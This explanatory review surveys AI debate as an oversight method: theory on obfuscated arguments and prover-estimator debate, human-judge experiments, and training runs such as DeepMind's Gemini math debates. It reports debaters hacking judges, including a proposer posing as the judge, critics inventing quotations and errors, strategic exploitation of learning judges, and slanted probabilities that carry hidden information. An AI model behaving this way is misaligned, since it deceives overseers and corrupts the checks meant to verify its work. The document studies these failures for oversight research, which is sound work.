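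The judge would learn the same rule easily if the arguments arrived at random. It could call an argument misleading only when the argument has at least as much padding as one already known to be misleading. After 99 arguments, it would misjudge the next one only if that was the least padded misleading argument of all 100, which has at most a 1% chance. The judge would therefore make endless mistakes about padding only if an opponent searched for cases where the judge is uncertain, and debate training rewards debaters for finding those cases.

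### Opponents that respond to the judge

How well a judge copes with such opponents depends partly on who moves first. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) responds to it. Zrnic and colleagues show that the player who updates more often becomes the follower, as the owner of a spam filter does by retraining it every few hours.

They point out that in a zero-sum game, moving second is never worse than moving first. Suppose a debater has two misleading tactics and the judge can guard against only one at a time. If the judge commits first, the debater succeeds every time by using the other tactic. If the debater commits first, the judge guards against the chosen tactic and the debater always fails. This favours updating the judge often, but the judge may need many updates. In their simulations, the faster side made 100 or 200 updates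 for every one by the slower side.

Fast updates can benefit both sides when the game isn't zero-sum. In one of their examples, people can inflate a measurement by up to two units to improve a predicted score. If the prediction rule changes slowly, they inflate it by the full two units. The designer expects this and gives the measurement a fifth of its normal weight, so people gain 0.4. If the rule adapts quickly, people do better by inflating it by only one unit, because the rule then gives it half its normal weight and they gain 0.5. The extra prediction error also falls, from 0.4 to 0.25. Debaters facing a quickly updated judge might similarly use a trick sparingly, but only if they could foresee the judge's response, which ordinary debate training doesn't teach them to do.

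A debater with that foresight could also exploit a judge that learns in a predictable way. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study learners who do about as well in the long run as if they had always played the best single action. Many popular learning algorithms achieve this by favouring whichever action has the best record so far. The following game, adapted from theirs, shows how an opponent who plans ahead can exploit this habit. The first number in each cell is the opponent's payoff, and the second is the learner's.

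| Opponent's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

An opponent who committed to one fixed mix of Top and Bottom could earn no more than 0 per round. Suppose instead that it plays Top for 500 rounds. The learner settles on Left, whose record climbs to +5, while the record of Mid sinks to −500. The opponent then switches to Bottom. After about five rounds, Left loses its lead and the learner moves to Right. Mid would now earn the learner 1 per round, but its record takes the rest of the game to recover. While the learner plays Right, the opponent earns 2 per round, or about 990 in total.

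The learner meets the usual standard, since no single action would have earned it noticeably more than 0 over the whole game. A judge that trusts a style of argument because of its past record could be vulnerable in the same way if a debater used the style honestly for a long time and then abused it.

Deng and colleagues also prove that this exploitation is impossible in several situations, including games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total and games where the learner has only two actions. A judge that only accepts or rejects has two actions, but one that chooses among several ways of weighing arguments has more. A learner is also safe if it meets a stricter condition called no swap regret, which means it would not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. The learner in the example fails this condition, because it would have earned almost 500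 more by playing Mid whenever it played Right.

In debate, the opposing debater may be learning as well as the judge. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a player who plans ahead against two learners cannot secure even the payoff it would get by committing to a strategy first.

Debaters also have far more actions than the players in these small games. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, treat every possible text as an action and give an algorithm that can still learn. After T rounds with N actions, its total reward falls short of the best single action's by an amount proportional to √(T ln N). With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, that is about 2.6% per round after a million debates, ignoring a constant factor. The algorithm needs a subroutine that can find the best reply to all the opponent's past actions, even after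 random noise has been added to the payoffs. The guarantee covers the debater's reward and doesn't limit the judge's mistakes, since a debater could earn that reward by being persuasive.

### Why experience may not reveal an obfuscated argument

None of the mistake limits above accounts for how much computation the judge needs, but obfuscated arguments are hard because finding the flaw takes too much computation.

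*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* develops the factoring example by splitting the possible factors into intervals. In a small case, a proposer claims that 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, which is about 92.9. The proposer therefore makes four subclaims: 8,633 has no factor from 2 to 23, none from 24 to 46, none from 47 to 69 and none from 70 to 92. The critic tries the numbers one by one, finds that 89 × 97 = 8,633, and challenges the last subclaim.

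If we replace 8,633 with the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each, a fast test shows that one of the subclaims is false, as with RSA-2048, but finding out which one is infeasible. If the proposer makes ten subclaims, the critic has to guess. If the proposer splits the chosen interval into ten again each round, the critic's chance of having guessed correctly every time after ten rounds is one in ten billion, and the remaining interval would still be far too large to search.

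Suppose the judge has heard a thousand such debates and learned the true factors after each one. Knowing those factors does not help it factor a new number made from fresh primes. More generally, if a judge could feasibly learn to locate the false subclaim from past examples, the same learning would be a practical way to break RSA encryption. Anyone can generate millions of examples with known answers in an afternoon by multiplying pairs of random primes, without holding any debates.

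This doesn't contradict the mistake limits. A judge could use every computer program of up to 1,000 bits as a candidate rule. A program that tries all possible factors easily fits, so majority voting would make only about 1,000 mistakes. But each vote would require running about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs, some of them for longer than the age of the universe.

The judge could learn to ignore the intervals here and ask for the fast test, but other questions may have no such shortcut.

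*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests testing whether the proposer could know what it claims to know. The critic secretly picks two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of the proposer the same kind of question about the product. If the copy answers falsely, the critic can prove it. If the copy admits it doesn't know, its answer casts doubt on the original subclaims. This works only if the critic can make problems that look like the real ones and have known answers. That is easy for factoring but infeasible for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, where making a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one. In a reply to a reader, one of the researchers said they didn't know how to make the protocol work, because they couldn't define precisely when two problems are similar enough.

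Saving the judge's time doesn't solve the problem either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge can check a computation with a million logic gates by reading only about 23 bits of the debate and its input. The proposer writes down the value at every gate, the critic points to one error, and the judge checks that gate. But the paper's general results assume all-powerful debaters, who can always find the error.

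*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) drops that assumption but requires the proposer to write out the whole argument in steps a human could check. This avoids obfuscation because nothing stays hidden in a subclaim. But for a large software change, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

### How prover-estimator debate works

In prover-estimator debate, the critic only has to estimate probabilities, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it the estimator and call the proposer the prover. The debate goes as follows:

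1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic gives a probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol draws a random answer with that probability and pays the proposer a small opening reward if it matches the proposer's own.
2. The proposer says whether the critic's probability was too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The critic gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
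4. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out whether the original claim would then be true. It compares the result with the critic's earlier probability. The proposer gains if the difference is in the direction it predicted and loses if it is in the other direction.
5. The proposer picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 start again with that subclaim as the claim.
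6. At the last level, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the protocol compares the verdict with the critic's probability in the same way.

The critic loses whatever the proposer gains. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, and ρ also limits how fragile an argument can be.

The factoring example shows how this protects the critic. The proposer claims that a composite number is prime and splits the possible factors into ten intervals. The critic runs the fast test and puts the probability of "prime" near zero, so the opening reward is almost nothing. The critic then says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This is consistent with its first answer, so the proposer gains nothing from the comparison.

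Each subclaim now has a 90% probability of being true. The proposer must pick one and bet that 90% is too high or too low. If it bets on too low, it wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, which averages zero. To do better, it would have to know something about where the factor is.

For other questions, the critic needs similar probabilities that this particular proposer can't beat on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist by describing a learning procedure. It starts by treating every combination of subclaims as equally likely. Whenever a test based on the proposer's behaviour can distinguish the probabilities from the truth, the procedure adjusts them to reduce the difference. The researchers show that it needs only a limited number of adjustments.

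Nobody could run this procedure, although it looks like a critic learning from past debates, because every adjustment requires right answers that would take exponential computation to find. The judge doesn't learn in this theory. Its verdicts are fixed answers to fixed questions, and only the debaters change during training.

### What the theorem promises

The first half of the theorem, completeness, guarantees that a proposer with a true claim can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any critic, where d is the number of rounds of subclaims, if it can answer all of its own subclaims and its argument isn't too fragile. With ρ = 2 and three rounds, that is 1/16. The second half, soundness, limits what a dishonest proposer can earn. In the same example, for every proposer, some critic can hold its average reward to at most 1/16 times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a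 small error. A proposer that is right 70% of the time then earns at most about 0.7/16 against that critic, so it would gain by becoming more accurate.

Soundness guarantees that each proposer has a good critic, but not that any single critic is good against all proposers. Training therefore has to reach a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the proposer leads and the critic follows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the critic several times per proposer update. This fits Zrnic and colleagues' finding that the player that updates faster becomes the follower.

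Training would have to get very close to that equilibrium. With ρ = 2 and three rounds, guaranteeing 95% correct answers requires that neither debater could improve its average reward by more than 1/1,600. The critic may also have to be large. With three subclaims per round, the theorem's limit on its size is about 35 billion operations per bit of the question, ignoring a constant factor. A trained critic might need far fewer operations. An experiment described later tested whether reinforcement learning can produce such debaters.

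### Why a true argument has to be stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if small errors in its subclaims can cause only small errors in its conclusion. If each subclaim of a stable argument has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a ρ% chance of being wrong.

An honest proposer needs this because of how the payoffs work. In a debate with one round of subclaims and ρ = 4, the proposer earns the opening reward of 1/16 if both debaters are honest and the claim is true. A dishonest critic can withhold that reward by saying the claim is certainly false, but the probabilities it gives later must then be consistent with that false statement.

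Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. To make the claim look false, the critic has to understate the probability for at least one supporting study by 1/4 or more. The proposer picks that study, the judge confirms that it supports the drug, and the proposer collects at least 1/4, so the critic loses more than it saved.

Suppose the claim depends on 99 steps that must all be correct, as in a mathematical proof. The critic says that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be wrong. Every step's probability is then off by only 1/99. The proposer receives a reward of 1/99, less than the 1/16 it would have received with an honest critic, so the critic gains by lying. Setting ρ to 99 would remove this incentive to lie, but it would also shrink the honest proposer's reward to about 1/9,800, which is so small that debaters would find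 it hard to learn from.

Soundness doesn't require stability, because the critic can find probabilities the proposer can't beat no matter how the subclaims combine. Fragile arguments therefore don't help false claims win. The July 2026 correction changed the definition of stability to limit errors in each subclaim's overall probability, rather than in its probability given the other subclaims.

### Criticisms of the protocol

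How much this helps depends on how many true claims have stable arguments. In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving say that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the claim, but leave open how often that happens in practice. A judge might also struggle to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent.

Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments with Christiano, replied that the result shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether such arguments are a problem. She said the difficulty was always telling honest complicated arguments from dishonest ones, and that anyone could get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She added that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed. Her objection seems right for proofs and other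 long chains of reasoning, though the protocol accepts stable arguments that a cruder rule against complexity would reject.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if the judge has a consistent bias, such as finding every gloomy claim improbable. The proposer could steer towards subclaims where the bias helps it, and the critic would lose whether it disagreed with the judge or contradicted itself. Irving answered that if judgments are biased, even checking every step without debate could be unsafe. The theorem therefore doesn't cover such biases. It also doesn't cover cases where the proposer knows something the critic doesn't, because the proof assumes that the two have similar abilities.

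Debates may be unsafe to learn from even when their verdicts are correct. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) studied the 2024 protocol, where a proposer states probabilities and loses only if one is noticeably wrong. The proposer can shade each figure slightly without affecting the result, and the information it conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest checking for small errors that persist over many rounds. Retraining a judge on such transcripts might pass the slant on to it, although the paper doesn't test this.

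### A simpler protocol and its limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critic's probabilities with random checks. The proposer breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic calculates how fragile the argument is, and the proposer loses at once if the fragility exceeds ρ. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter most, and the process repeats until the judge can check a single fact.

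In their example, the proposer says that two-thirds of published papers support a claim, when most don't. At least a sixth of all the papers must then have been misdescribed, so checking one of the supposed supporters at random exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time. If the proposer instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could change the result, and the critic can reject the argument as too fragile.

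With ρ = 4 and three rounds, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64, so 300 repetitions catch it about 99% of the time. Checking every fact under 99 papers per round would instead take almost a million judgments. The guarantee holds for each question, whereas prover-estimator debate is reliable only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so training no longer has to make one side lead. The critic needs to know only how the subclaims combine, not which ones are false. But the protocol accepts exactly the same stable arguments as before, so Barnes's objection still applies.

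Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and reading the answers. When every step has a fragility of at least 4, a checker that is right 90% of the time needs at least 52 judgments for a three-round argument, even if the critic is honest and the checker sees the whole argument. As an example of using extra structure, they cite Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), who need no second debater when the answers to the judge's questions follow certain algebraic patterns.

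Experience from past debates could be another source of structure, though Li and colleagues don't discuss it. The lower bound allows the answer to each new question to be unrelated to earlier answers, and then remembering old debates doesn't help. But if the same kinds of subclaim keep turning out to be false, a judge that remembered them could tell the critic where to look first. Whether real misleading arguments repeat in this way is an empirical question.

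## Experiments with people as judges

Having people debate is the most direct way to find out whether dishonest debaters run out of tricks. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a question, and the other tried to win with a worse one. Whenever a dishonest tactic kept working, the researchers changed the rules and tried again.

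### Changing the rules to stop dishonest debaters

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a good grasp of the concepts. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Most of the debating was among team members, with help from hired contractors. The team aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

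At first the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, but worried that the workers would rush. They switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and who spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

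Dishonest debaters could avoid committing to a position. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. To stop this, the researchers made both sides break their arguments into short claims and object to each other's claims. Each new round then dealt with a single disputed claim, and whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate.

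Each argument had to fit into 250 characters, so its terms were seldom precise, and this made vagueness more useful to dishonest debaters. In a puzzle about an iceberg with air trapped inside it, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the space it takes up below the waterline) increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't raise the water. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would raise the water, but the displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked, and the honest debater rarely had room to explain the switch.

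The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy has to say whether the displacement includes the air, but it doesn't know which step is under attack. The honest debater can then attack whichever step the answer makes false. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers tried to approximate copying. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters could replay the debate from the point where the unclear term first appeared, which required some good faith. Alternatively, a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate could answer.

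Dishonest debaters could also mislead using only true claims, by breaking a problem down so that each claim was correct but the claims together pointed to the wrong answer. The honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute, and none of them was false. In their second report, Barnes and Christiano add a question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything both sides have said. The honest debater can choose that question instead of a single claim and explain why the true claims are misleading.

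The second report also describes a trick in which debaters overstate their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. A debater who puts it at 99.99% will look more accurate than one who honestly says 98%, except in the 2% of cases where the claim is false. If the reward depends only on who wins, overconfidence is the better strategy. The researchers therefore proposed a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes so heavily that reporting the honest figure scores best on average.

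None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments, which the team had first noticed in 2019 and still could not counter. Honest arguments were also hard to check. Barnes and Christiano mapped two of them, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a final claim to side with the honest debater on it.

The team preferred quick internal trials to statistical comparisons, so its reports are better evidence that a tactic exists than of how often it works. The researchers had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws in the obfuscated arguments. It was mostly the researchers who learned, and they used what they learned to improve the rules, as a regulator might, rather than to train judges to see through each trick. The sequence resembles the refreshes in the market model in that a small group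 of people kept finding new tactics after losing old ones.

### Debates about a hidden text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) measured how often judges were right. Two debaters read a science fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge could see only the short passages of the story that the debaters quoted, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge could ask questions, and had to state how likely each answer was and decide whether to continue, with a small points penalty for continuing.

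For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser, who defended the wrong answer half of the time. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges between February and August 2023. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and six were researchers on the project. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the debater and adviser, with these results:

| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
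|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% |
| People | Single adviser | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Single adviser | 76 | 80% |

When people did the arguing, judges were right ten percentage points more often with debate than with a single adviser (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for sessions with a single adviser. Dishonest human advisers deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of their mistakes with a human adviser, judges had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser.

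In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could rebut a lie. Requiring a second round would prevent early stopping without the judge having to learn anything.

Michael and colleagues conclude that as debaters become more skilled, judges do better with debate and worse with a single adviser. They base this on a comparison of GPT-4 with people, not on debaters improving over time. The evidence is fairly thin, since GPT-4's results did not differ significantly from the human results in either format. GPT-4 was also oddly bad at defending wrong answers, with judges right 87% of the time when it did so, compared with 74% when it defended right ones.

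Obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in these debates. That may be because disputes about a story are easier to settle with a quotation than disputes about buoyancy. Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) later found the same advantage for human judges with AI debaters. The judges made fewer errors with debate than with a single adviser, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

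It is less clear how well free-form debate works on harder material. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines its limits. *nyu code debates update postmortem* describes an earlier project that asked people who couldn't program to judge which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with AI models debating or advising them. The researchers dropped the project in that form after two pilots.

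### Correcting wrong answers and protecting right ones

In the hidden-text experiments, judges started with almost no opinion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues published in October 2026, studies judges who already have one. The researchers recruited about 690 people online and asked them about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. They analysed the answers of 507 people after excluding the rest for reasons such as failing an attention check.

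Each participant chose between two specific statements. One pair, for example, was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and then gave up. The participant then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements, and chose again. The results for the two main groups were as follows:

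| | Debate (92 people) | Single adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41% | 51% |
| Right after | 58% | 49% |
| Wrong before, right after | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right before, wrong after | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence | 58, rising to 68 | 57, rising to 73 |

The improvement under debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). The gap between the groups' final accuracies, 58% and 49%, could be due to chance, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower.

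A single adviser corrected wrong answers about as often as a debate did, but it also persuaded 44% of the people who had been right to change their answer, compared with 11% for debate. People tended to follow the adviser whether or not it was honest. The opposing debater seems to have helped mainly by protecting people from being misled, and less by correcting mistakes they already held.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate raised people's accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points compared with a single adviser. Among judges with mainstream views who began with the right answer on the COVID-19 claims, about 13% abandoned it after a debate and 36% after hearing a single adviser. These percentages are calculated from the figures the paper gives for each kind of change.

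Looking things up may not give people the same protection. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. Even a clear gain would have shown only that people had learned about supersonic aircraft, not that they were harder to fool about anything else.

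Combining judges helped somewhat more. When the researchers grouped the answers of people who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. In a separate condition, people talked in small groups after the debate, but this did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

### People and AI models compared

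Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges that were weaker than the debaters. Their title suggests that debate doesn't help such judges, but the results vary a good deal by model:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

The improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant, but the changes for Gemini and Claude were not. Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, probably because the answers were in their training data, so they had little room to improve. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than people were.

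To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed some AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 10 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 7, both significant. It made almost no difference for GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4. The instructions may have confused the models, because the judges had to answer from an assigned point of view but also abandon it if the debate gave good enough reasons.

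Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beats a single adviser when the AI judge is capable enough. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people were right 70.1% of the time and ordinary AI judges 69.8%, while AI judges role-playing particular people reached 78.5%. These results give little reason to think that people are better debate judges than AI models in general. They suggest that developers should test each AI judge before relying on it, because debate made some AI judges worse.

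### Whether judges improve with practice

Each of these gains occurred within a single debate. No published experiment appears to have followed the same judges through many debates while the debaters adapted to them.

Michael and colleagues came closest to testing whether judges improve over repeated debates. The same people debated and judged for months. The researchers showed them the right answer after every session and ranked them in each role on leaderboards, so that judges could adjust after mistakes. However, the main results pool all the sessions in each format, so they don't show whether anyone improved.

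Judges usually ruled against a debater whom they caught in an obvious lie, although the researchers never told them to punish lies heavily. This is one sign that the judges developed a shared way of judging. Dishonest debaters could exploit the habit of punishing lies. Some judges chose the wrong answer because a dishonest debater had convinced them that the honest one was lying.

Analyzing the same data more closely might not show whether practice helped, because judges made only about 24 mistakes in the 154 debates between people. If 16 had come in the first half and 8 in the second, the error rate would have halved, but a difference of that size could still be due to chance.

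The later experiments were even less suited to the question. Rahman and colleagues' participants judged an average of about nine debates each, which left little time to learn. Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate, to keep one debate from influencing how people judged the next. That was sensible for measuring the effect of a single debate, but it meant that judges couldn't learn from earlier debates, which might have made them harder to fool.

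To detect a fall in the judges' error rate from 20% to 10% with reasonable reliability, researchers would need about 200 debates from early in the judges' experience and another 200 from late in it. AI debaters could now produce these cheaply. The debaters would also need to find out which of their arguments had worked and change tactics in response, because a judge who improves against unchanging debaters may have learned only those debaters' habits.

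## Experiments that train debaters against a fixed judge

AI debaters can argue thousands of times and adjust based on what won, which people in the human experiments had little chance to do. In most training experiments, though, the judge never changes. The market model predicts that debaters will settle on one tactic and keep using it, because the judge never learns to reject it.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

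In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed of these experiments. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run.

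The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The debater model started slightly below the judge's level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was judging a stronger one for most of the training.

In each debate, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic wrote one critique of it. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the debaters split the reward according to its votes. Both debaters could reason privately at any length, but neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning. Critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words received a penalty that grew with the excess, while solutions had no word limit.

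Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient reveals failures that accuracy can hide. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge is right 80% of the time, and its coefficient is 0.52. If the proposer then learns to persuade the judge to accept 68 of the correct solutions and 26 of the wrong ones, the judge is still right 72% of the time, but its coefficient falls to 0.20.

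### What the critic prevented

Without a critic, the proposer's reward rose throughout training. Its accuracy rose at first, peaked and then fell, and the judge's coefficient declined steadily. With a critic, the coefficient held for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The peaks on held-out problems were as follows:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
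| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on true answers. The gain was only two percentage points, and the comparison rests on three runs without a critic, four with one, and one on true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% chance that debate's peak is really higher, but they warn that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

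The difference after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. Debate took longer to reach its peak. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch taught the model to solve problems.

The proposer without a critic came to rely mainly on including commentary that posed as the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Although the judge's weights did not change, its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly repeated the proposer's steps without questioning them. A fixed judge can thus become less careful during training because the debaters have changed what it reads.

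Proposers trained with a critic still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but they did not develop the other habits. The researchers don't know exactly how the critic prevented them.

However, the critic did not become honest. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped, which convinced the judge, and to quibble over the wording of problems, which sometimes won it a few votes but seldom a majority. The critic was instructed in some runs to confirm correct solutions and put the truth ahead of winning, and in others to make the strongest case against the solution, but it ended up behaving the same way under both.

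Training also taught the proposer to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers. At first it gave wrong answers as told, and sometimes revealed this by mentioning the instruction in its solution. Its accuracy then rose to about the usual peak, with or without a critic, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model may drop an instruction more easily than a goal it learned in training.

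### Whether the debaters cycled

A win rate can stay stable while both debaters improve at the same pace. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues matched debaters against opponents saved slightly earlier or later in training, in a run with a 100-word limit. The proposer improved against a given critic for about the first 40% of training, and the critic improved for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

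If the debaters had been cycling, each would probably have kept beating slightly older versions of its opponent, as happened early in training. The test could have missed a very slow cycle, or one that finished between two saved versions. It still gives some support to the idea that debaters settle down when the judge cannot learn. It provides little evidence about the market model's cycle, which starts only when buyers learn.

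### A weaker judge and an extra round

The judge in the main experiment could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. To test a judge that had to rely more on the debaters, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer learned to exploit this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed this, and letting the proposer answer the critique slowed it more.

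With this extra turn, training against the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with a critic and the normal judge. The weakened judge started out worse but deteriorated at a similar rate. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than how good the judge is at the start. In preliminary tests, the extra turn made no difference with the normal judge.

The debates themselves were less encouraging. When the critic spoke last before the weakened judge, it often bluffed, inventing quotations or accusing the proposer of misreading the problem. When the proposer could reply, it used emphatic formatting and accused the critic in turn. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics after hearing both. In another run, the researchers told the critic to mislead the weakened judge. Throughout training, the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting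 its claims, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as usual.

Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways of helping the judge without a critic. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions. The proposer learned to exploit this format faster than the ordinary one, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the other, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell more quickly, perhaps because following the format took effort away from solving the problem.

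### Why the critic needed a word limit

The good results depended on the word limit. Kenton and colleagues explain in a blog post about the experiment that without a limit, the critic exploited the judge and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They attribute this to the critic's advantage of moving second. The proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack, while the critic can read the solution before choosing its attack.

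In the paper, Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. The blog post suggests more generally that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents this.

A word limit is a crude way to restrict the critic. With 100 words, a critic can point out a wrong sum but may not have room to explain a subtle error in a long argument. With 150 words, the critic was already more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The researchers would like to find other ways to balance the game, such as different rules or a stronger judge.

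They are less troubled by the critic's dishonesty itself, because the developer discards the debate after training. They care more about whether the critic's attacks improved the model's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty, but they say it fell short of this comparison because many of its appeals to the judge were silly and superficial. Dishonest critics would also be a problem for a developer who wanted to use whole debates after training, such as to help a person check an answer.

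### When the judge rejects correct answers

Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which another group trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on an easier set of competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose and ended higher than without a critic. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it had found a mistake, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers.

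In the longer debate, where the critic spoke twice, the critic also learned to sound agreeable in its first turn and attack only in its second. The judge's agreement with the true answers dropped sharply after about 50 training steps. With a stronger judge, the same Qwen model, agreement also fell, but more slowly.

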